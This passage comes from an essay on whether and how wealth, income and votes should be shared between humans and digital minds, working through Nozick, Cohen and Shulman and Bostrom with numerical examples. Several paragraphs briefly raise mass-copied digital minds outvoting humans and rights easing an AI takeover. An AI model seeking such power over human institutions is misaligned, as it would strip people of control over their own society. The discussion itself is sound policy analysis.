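The digital mind's efficiency gives it an overwhelming claim if the aim is to maximise total well-being, but only a tiny one if the aim is to make everyone equally well off, because $83 makes it as well off as a human with $9,917. Rawls's rule about the worst off would lead to an equal split of the money here, since he compared people's resources, not their well-being. In reality humans gain less from each extra dollar, so even someone who wanted to maximise total well-being might leave the human something. Shulman and Bostrom's problem therefore mainly affects people who think resources should go wherever they do the most good, and most of the egalitarians who answered Nozick don't think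 that.

Arguments for sharing wealth among humans might extend to digital minds, but each needs to be checked separately. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone should benefit from technological breakthroughs. They appeal to human rights, beneficence, the contingencies of birth, the "global tree of knowledge" and global economic justice. Beneficence extends easily to any being that we can help. The point that nobody chooses where they are born also extends easily, since no mind chooses to start out as software that somebody else owns. The appeal to human rights would need a further argument that digital minds have similar rights.

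Even a theory that forbids the state to take human wealth might require owners to give some of it away. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* mentions a paper arguing that contractualist theories, which judge acts by principles that people could agree on, demand as much giving as utilitarianism does. The post guesses that this wouldn't help super-beneficiaries, because they are unlikely to die or suffer badly without the money. But some might die without it. Shulman and Bostrom describe an economy in which owners routinely erase minds to make room for newer versions, and a mind there would need money for hardware to stay alive.

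Digital minds could also have a claim that needs no egalitarian principle. Suppose a digital mind has the same rights as a person, and a company forces it to work and makes $250,000 from what it produces. Nozick's own theory counts this as an injustice, and his principle of rectification would require the company to make up for it. Bostrom and Shulman add that AIs might deserve compensation for restrictions placed on them for public safety, or for the great benefits they bring to others. These claims could become very large if digital minds did most of the world's work. But only the minds that did the work or bore the restrictions could make them, and only against those who were responsible or had benefited. No digital mind could use them to claim what Chamberlain earned before such minds existed.

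## Limits on transfers from humans to digital minds

Cohen wanted to limit large holdings because they give their owners power over other people. This argument applies whether or not the owner is human, so it can also justify limits on what humans transfer to digital minds. His other replies can justify protecting humans, because humans too can lose from exchanges they took no part in.

### Copies that act together

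A cap on each person's wealth would do little to restrain minds that can copy themselves. Suppose nobody may hold more than $200,000 and a digital mind has $260,000. If it copies itself and gives the copy half the money, each holds $130,000. They want the same things, at least at first, so together they can do whatever a single owner could. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from a paper on AI persons who live very differently from humans, Schwitzgebel thinks the copy should probably get half the money even without a cap, since people shouldn't create oppressed duplicates of themselves.

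A $10 limit on each person's election spending has the same weakness. A million copies could legally spend $10 million, more than 14 times the $690,000 that an election might cost in the fans' society. Bostrom and Shulman warn that campaign finance laws may need revision because they assume people find it hard to coordinate. They also suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, which could include a single spending limit.

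Copies can also outvote humans without having any money. If 999,000 digital minds joined a society of 1,000 humans and everyone had one vote, the digital minds would have 99.9 per cent of the votes and could rewrite the tax and property laws. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that some rights for digital people could ease a takeover by giving them more legitimate power. It also discusses a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would give them no such power. Under this right, nobody could reload a saved copy of a mind that had objected.

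The power objection is therefore a good reason to limit what a group of copies may own and how many votes it may cast, but not to deny a mind the electricity it needs to run, since that electricity gives it no power over anyone.

Being clever is no more reason to pay a digital mind less than it is to pay a human less. But capable minds could turn modest transfers into large fortunes. Suppose a human earns 5 per cent a year on her investments and a digital mind earns 50 per cent. After twenty years, $1,000 would grow to about $2,650 for the human and about $3.3 million for the digital mind. A tax on large holdings would deal with this better than a limit on the original gift.

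Such limits can also wrong the minds they restrain. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that the danger of creating threatening AI systems interacts with the danger of mistreating systems that matter morally. An egalitarian has to take both dangers into account.

### Humans outside the transfer

Suppose a rich woman leaves $1 million to a group of digital minds in a town with a fixed supply of electricity, on which 1,000 other people spend $1,000 each a year. If the digital minds spend the whole bequest on electricity in one year, total spending doubles, and so does the price. The other people then get half as much electricity for their $1,000, though they had no part in the gift.

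Transfers to digital minds would probably raise the price of electricity and hardware, because digital minds need little else. This is easier to predict than the effect of a thousand rich basketball stars on the price of housing, which depended on the stars' tastes. The increase may not last, since digital minds might help build power stations, and their work could make other things cheaper. But if people couldn't heat their homes in the meantime, they would lose something that an egalitarian's starting shares were supposed to secure.

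A libertarian will say that the woman could leave her money to anyone she liked. Nozick's proviso protects the townspeople only against extreme poverty, and it doesn't protect digital minds.

Cohen's point about what the fans agreed to also applies to people who buy digital workers. A million people who each buy two have not agreed to live in a society where digital minds outnumber them two to one. They can vote to limit the number of digital minds without contradicting what they agreed to as buyers.

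### A basic income for humans and digital minds

People often propose a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, in case AI takes most human jobs. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could quickly exhaust the money if they had as strong a claim to it as humans do.

Suppose a fund pays out 1,000,000 units a year and there are 1,000 humans, so each can have 1,000 units. Each human needs 500 to live. Then 999,000 digital minds arrive, each of which needs only 0.5 units. The table shows what happens under different rules, both at this point and if the number of digital minds then doubles.

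| Rule | Digital minds | Each human gets | Each digital mind gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Equal payments | 999,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 for each human first | 999,000 | 500 | 0.5005 |
| Equal payments | 1,998,000 | 0.5003 | 0.5003 |
| 500 for each human first | 1,998,000 | 500 | 0.2503 |

With 999,000 digital minds, the fund can still support everyone, because the humans and digital minds together need 999,500 units. Equal payments would be a poor way to treat them as equals, since each digital mind would get twice what it needs and each human would get a five-hundredth of what she needs. If the fund first gives each human 500 units, just enough remains for the digital minds.

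But the available resources can support only 1,000 more digital minds. Once their number doubles, everyone's needs come to 1,499,000 units, which is more than there is to share. Equal payments would keep all the digital minds running, but all the humans would starve. Guaranteeing the humans' needs would leave each digital mind with half of what it needs.

If a fund were used to provide as many years of life as possible, humans would get nothing from the start, because keeping a human alive for one day takes about 1.4 units, enough to run a digital mind for nearly three years.

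The example assumes that the fund never grows, but digital minds would probably work, which could add to it. If the fund doubled along with the digital population, each digital mind would get about 0.75 units after the humans received their 500. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests tying a basic income to a measure such as total output or total capital, so that payments rise as the economy grows. It also points out that an equal payment to everyone leaves the absolute gaps between incomes unchanged, so it matters which taxes pay for it.

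Taxing the digital minds' wages might not bring in much. Shulman and Bostrom describe how firms could keep making new minds until wages fell to the cost of running one. Each mind would then earn about 0.5 units and have nothing to spare, so the state would have to tax the owners of land and hardware instead.

Even a fast-growing fund could fall behind the growth in the number of digital minds. Schwitzgebel notes that if every AI person made one copy a year, their numbers could grow a thousandfold in a decade. Over that decade, a fund that grew by 10 per cent a year would grow only 2.6-fold. After paying for the humans, it would have about 0.002 units for each digital mind. No way of dividing the fund can support everyone if anyone may create as many minds as they like.

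### Who may create minds

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would soon require limits on reproduction, which a purely human society might need only in the very long run.

One possible limit is to require creators to deposit enough money to support a new mind before they create it. At 5 per cent interest, a bond of 10 units would pay a digital mind's 0.5 units a year indefinitely, so the new mind would cost the fund nothing. But someone with 500,000 units could still pay for 50,000 minds that shared their politics. A quota of permits would limit the number of minds more reliably, though somebody would have to decide who gets the permits.

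Schwitzgebel suggests designing AI persons so that having children takes them roughly the same time and resources as it takes humans, though he admits that they could find this needlessly restrictive. He doubts that making copies wait before they can vote would be enough. A seven-year wait, similar to what many immigrants face, would stop someone from making a million voters just before an election, but the copies could still cause political chaos a few elections later.

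Shulman and Bostrom also mention the possibility that people who copy themselves would have to share their voting power with the copies. This seems reasonable on the day someone makes a million copies, but less so twenty years later, when each copy has its own friends and opinions and still has about a millionth of a vote because of something the original did. Limiting the creation of copies would be fairer than denying ordinary rights to copies that already exist.

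Some people would go further and avoid creating such minds at all. Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, applies an anti-natalist argument, one against having children, to super-beneficiaries and concludes that we are obliged not to create them. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a forum post, quotes a declaration by the institute that AI systems "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". Chomanski, in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, argues that creating artificial servants with humanlike moral status generally shouldn't be a crime, even though it may well be immoral.

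The basic-income problem comes from digital minds that nobody has provided for. A complete ban on creating digital minds would solve it, and a mind that never exists can't be left with too little. But if a mind would have a good life and its creator has paid for its upkeep, the cost to the fund is no reason to forbid creating it. A ban on such minds would need another reason, such as the power they could have in large numbers.

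Any of these limits would be hard to enforce. Caviola and Saad report several reasons to expect the number of digital minds to grow rapidly, including that the computers used to train the first one could be redirected to running many, and that the strong coordination needed to prevent this is unlikely to happen in time. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to monitor what happens inside privately owned computers. They suggest a digital inspector that reports any crimes and then erases its memory of the visit. This would be less intrusive than a human search if people had good reason to trust the inspector. A libertarian could still object to inspections of people who were not suspected of anything.

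### Whether favouring humans is prejudice

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like believing in racial supremacy. They are right to ask, because people have often given respectable-sounding reasons for oppressing other groups.

Giving a human 500 units and a digital mind 0.5 isn't in itself favouritism, because each gets what it needs. States already spend far more on some severely disabled people than on healthy ones. The hard case comes after the digital population has doubled, when supporting the humans leaves too little for the digital minds.

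One defence of putting humans first is that they might be more powerful than digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that some contractarian theories, which base justice on what people would agree to, would then give humans a large share. But the same theories could give humans very little if digital minds became more powerful.

Humans would also take a risk if they claimed priority on the grounds that they feel more than digital minds do. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that ranking persons by their degree of sentience would create a caste system. They add that humans would no longer rank highest if someone built a more sentient AI system.

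A better defence is that the same shortage may do less harm to a digital mind. A human who gets half the food she needs will eventually die, whereas a digital mind that gets half the electricity it needs might run at half speed, or stop for six months and then carry on. If some humans could hibernate safely, it would be reasonable to ask them to do so during a famine. This defence doesn't assume that humans matter more, but it works only if somebody reliably turns the digital minds back on, and it wouldn't justify deleting them.

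Shulman and Bostrom test a rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans in a similar position. They imagine people who can put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict this, because a few irresponsible people could bankrupt any welfare system. If it would be fair to restrict those people, it can be fair to restrict digital minds that copy themselves just as quickly.

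This is a good answer to the charge that limits on copying are mere prejudice, but it also applies to having children. With 999,000 digital minds, the fund has 500 units to spare, enough for 1,000 more digital minds or one more human. A law that forbade the copies because the fund couldn't afford them, but let humans have as many children as they liked, would fail the test. Yet if human parents had to deposit a bond on the same terms, a child would cost them 10,000 units, ten times what each human received when humans had the fund to themselves.

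There are reasons to treat human parents more leniently. Pregnancy takes nine months, which gives a society time to prepare, and most parents want to look after their children. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a firm creating minds for profit may not have that motivation. These reasons could justify sparing parents the bond, but not letting the human population grow without limit at the expense of digital minds that already exist.

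### New gains, unowned resources and existing holdings

A state that decided to give digital minds a share could tax new gains, give them resources that nobody owns yet, or take what people already own without their consent (expropriation). The replies to Nozick support these options to different degrees.

| Reply | New gains | Unowned resources | Existing holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers did not agree to the overall result | Removes one objection to a tax | Does not apply | Gives no reason to take them |
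| Shares can come with conditions | Supports a tax announced in advance | Supports conditions on new titles | Supports taking them only under conditions already in place |
| Outsiders can lose | Supports compensation for serious losses | Supports leaving some for latecomers | Supports limits if people lack necessities |
| Great wealth is power | Supports a tax on large gains | Supports limits on large claims | Supports breaking up the largest |
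| Property restricts liberty | Supports payments by owners | Supports shares for everyone | Supports charging owners rather than seizing what they own |

Taxing new gains fits the egalitarian replies best, because owners can know about the tax before they earn the money, and they keep what they already have. It could also raise more than seizing existing wealth. Suppose the fans own $10 billion and the work of digital minds adds $10 billion a year to their society's income. A 40 per cent tax on the new income would raise $12 billion in three years, more than everything the fans own. But if digital minds added little to the economy, the tax would raise little, and people who wanted to help them would be more tempted to take existing holdings.

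Resources that nobody owns are easier to share, because nobody has to give up a holding. According to Bostrom and Shulman, the overwhelming majority of future resources, even within the Solar System, are in outer space, so existing territorial and property arrangements are not a stable basis for dividing them. But if everyone were entitled to an equal share, people could get more by copying themselves, as with the basic income. And if the first to arrive could claim anything they liked, a society with access to space might quickly outgrow the others and gain the power to coerce them. The power objection can therefore justify limits on claims to unowned resources in space as well.

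The power objection is also the best egalitarian reason to take existing holdings, but it doesn't settle who should get them. If a billionaire has too much power, the state could divide his fortune among humans, digital minds or both. Giving it all to one digital mind would give that mind too much power instead. By contrast, a company that forced digital minds to work would owe them compensation on Nozick's own theory.

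Very fast digital minds give humans a particular reason to fear expropriation. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continued at their historical rate, but on a digital timescale, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. Suppose a human society has one expropriation every hundred years, and events in a digital society happen a thousand times as fast. The digital society would then have an expropriation about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year human life. If each took 1 per cent of a person's wealth, and she earned nothing more, $10,000 would shrink to about $3. Nobody knows whether political upheavals would speed up this much, but the possibility is a strong reason to protect existing holdings and collect any transfer through predictable taxes.

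### How much to set aside for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. For someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it may also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so much richer.

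The second claim depends entirely on that growth. If the state divided the basic-income fund this way, 1,000 humans would share 100 units, or a tenth of a unit each. The fund would have to be 5,000 times larger for their share to cover their needs. So the proposal is reasonable for an enormous future economy, but applying it to what humans own now would be disastrous.

Shulman and Bostrom defend the compromise as a hedge against moral error, a way to respect different moral views, and a practical way to avoid conflict. On their figures, someone who cares only about humans should take the compromise over a gamble between the two extremes unless she is more than 90 per cent sure that humans would get everything. Someone who cares only about total well-being should take it unless he is more than 99.99 per cent sure that super-beneficiaries would get everything. They can't both be right to be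 that confident, but one side might later become strong enough to break the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom consider preventing this the greater challenge.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest three minimum shares. They think the case for each is plausible, but weaker than for the one before. The first is that everyone should have access to a fantastically good life. The second is that everyone should get at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no aliens have a claim to them. The third is that the humans already alive should together control a significant fraction of all natural resources and wealth, such as a tenth, distributed broadly among them. A quadrillionth each for about eight billion people comes to 0.0008 per cent of the total. A tenth would be a thousand times the 0.01 per cent in the compromise.

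A utilitarian who wants only to maximise total well-being has little reason to grant humans that much. A principle that gave extra weight to whichever group was worse off could leave humans a share, but Cohen's worry about power gives a more direct reason to prefer the tenth. Humans with 0.01 per cent of everything might live very well, but they would depend on the goodwill of those who held the rest.

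Nozick would object that guaranteeing humans a tenth of total wealth imposes another pattern, which free exchange would upset. Suppose humans spend more on the work of digital minds than they earn from them, and the human share of wealth falls by 5 per cent a year. After 45 years it would have fallen from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, even though every human paid willingly. To keep their tenth, humans would have to tax digital minds' earnings, and they would need the egalitarian replies to Nozick to justify the tax.
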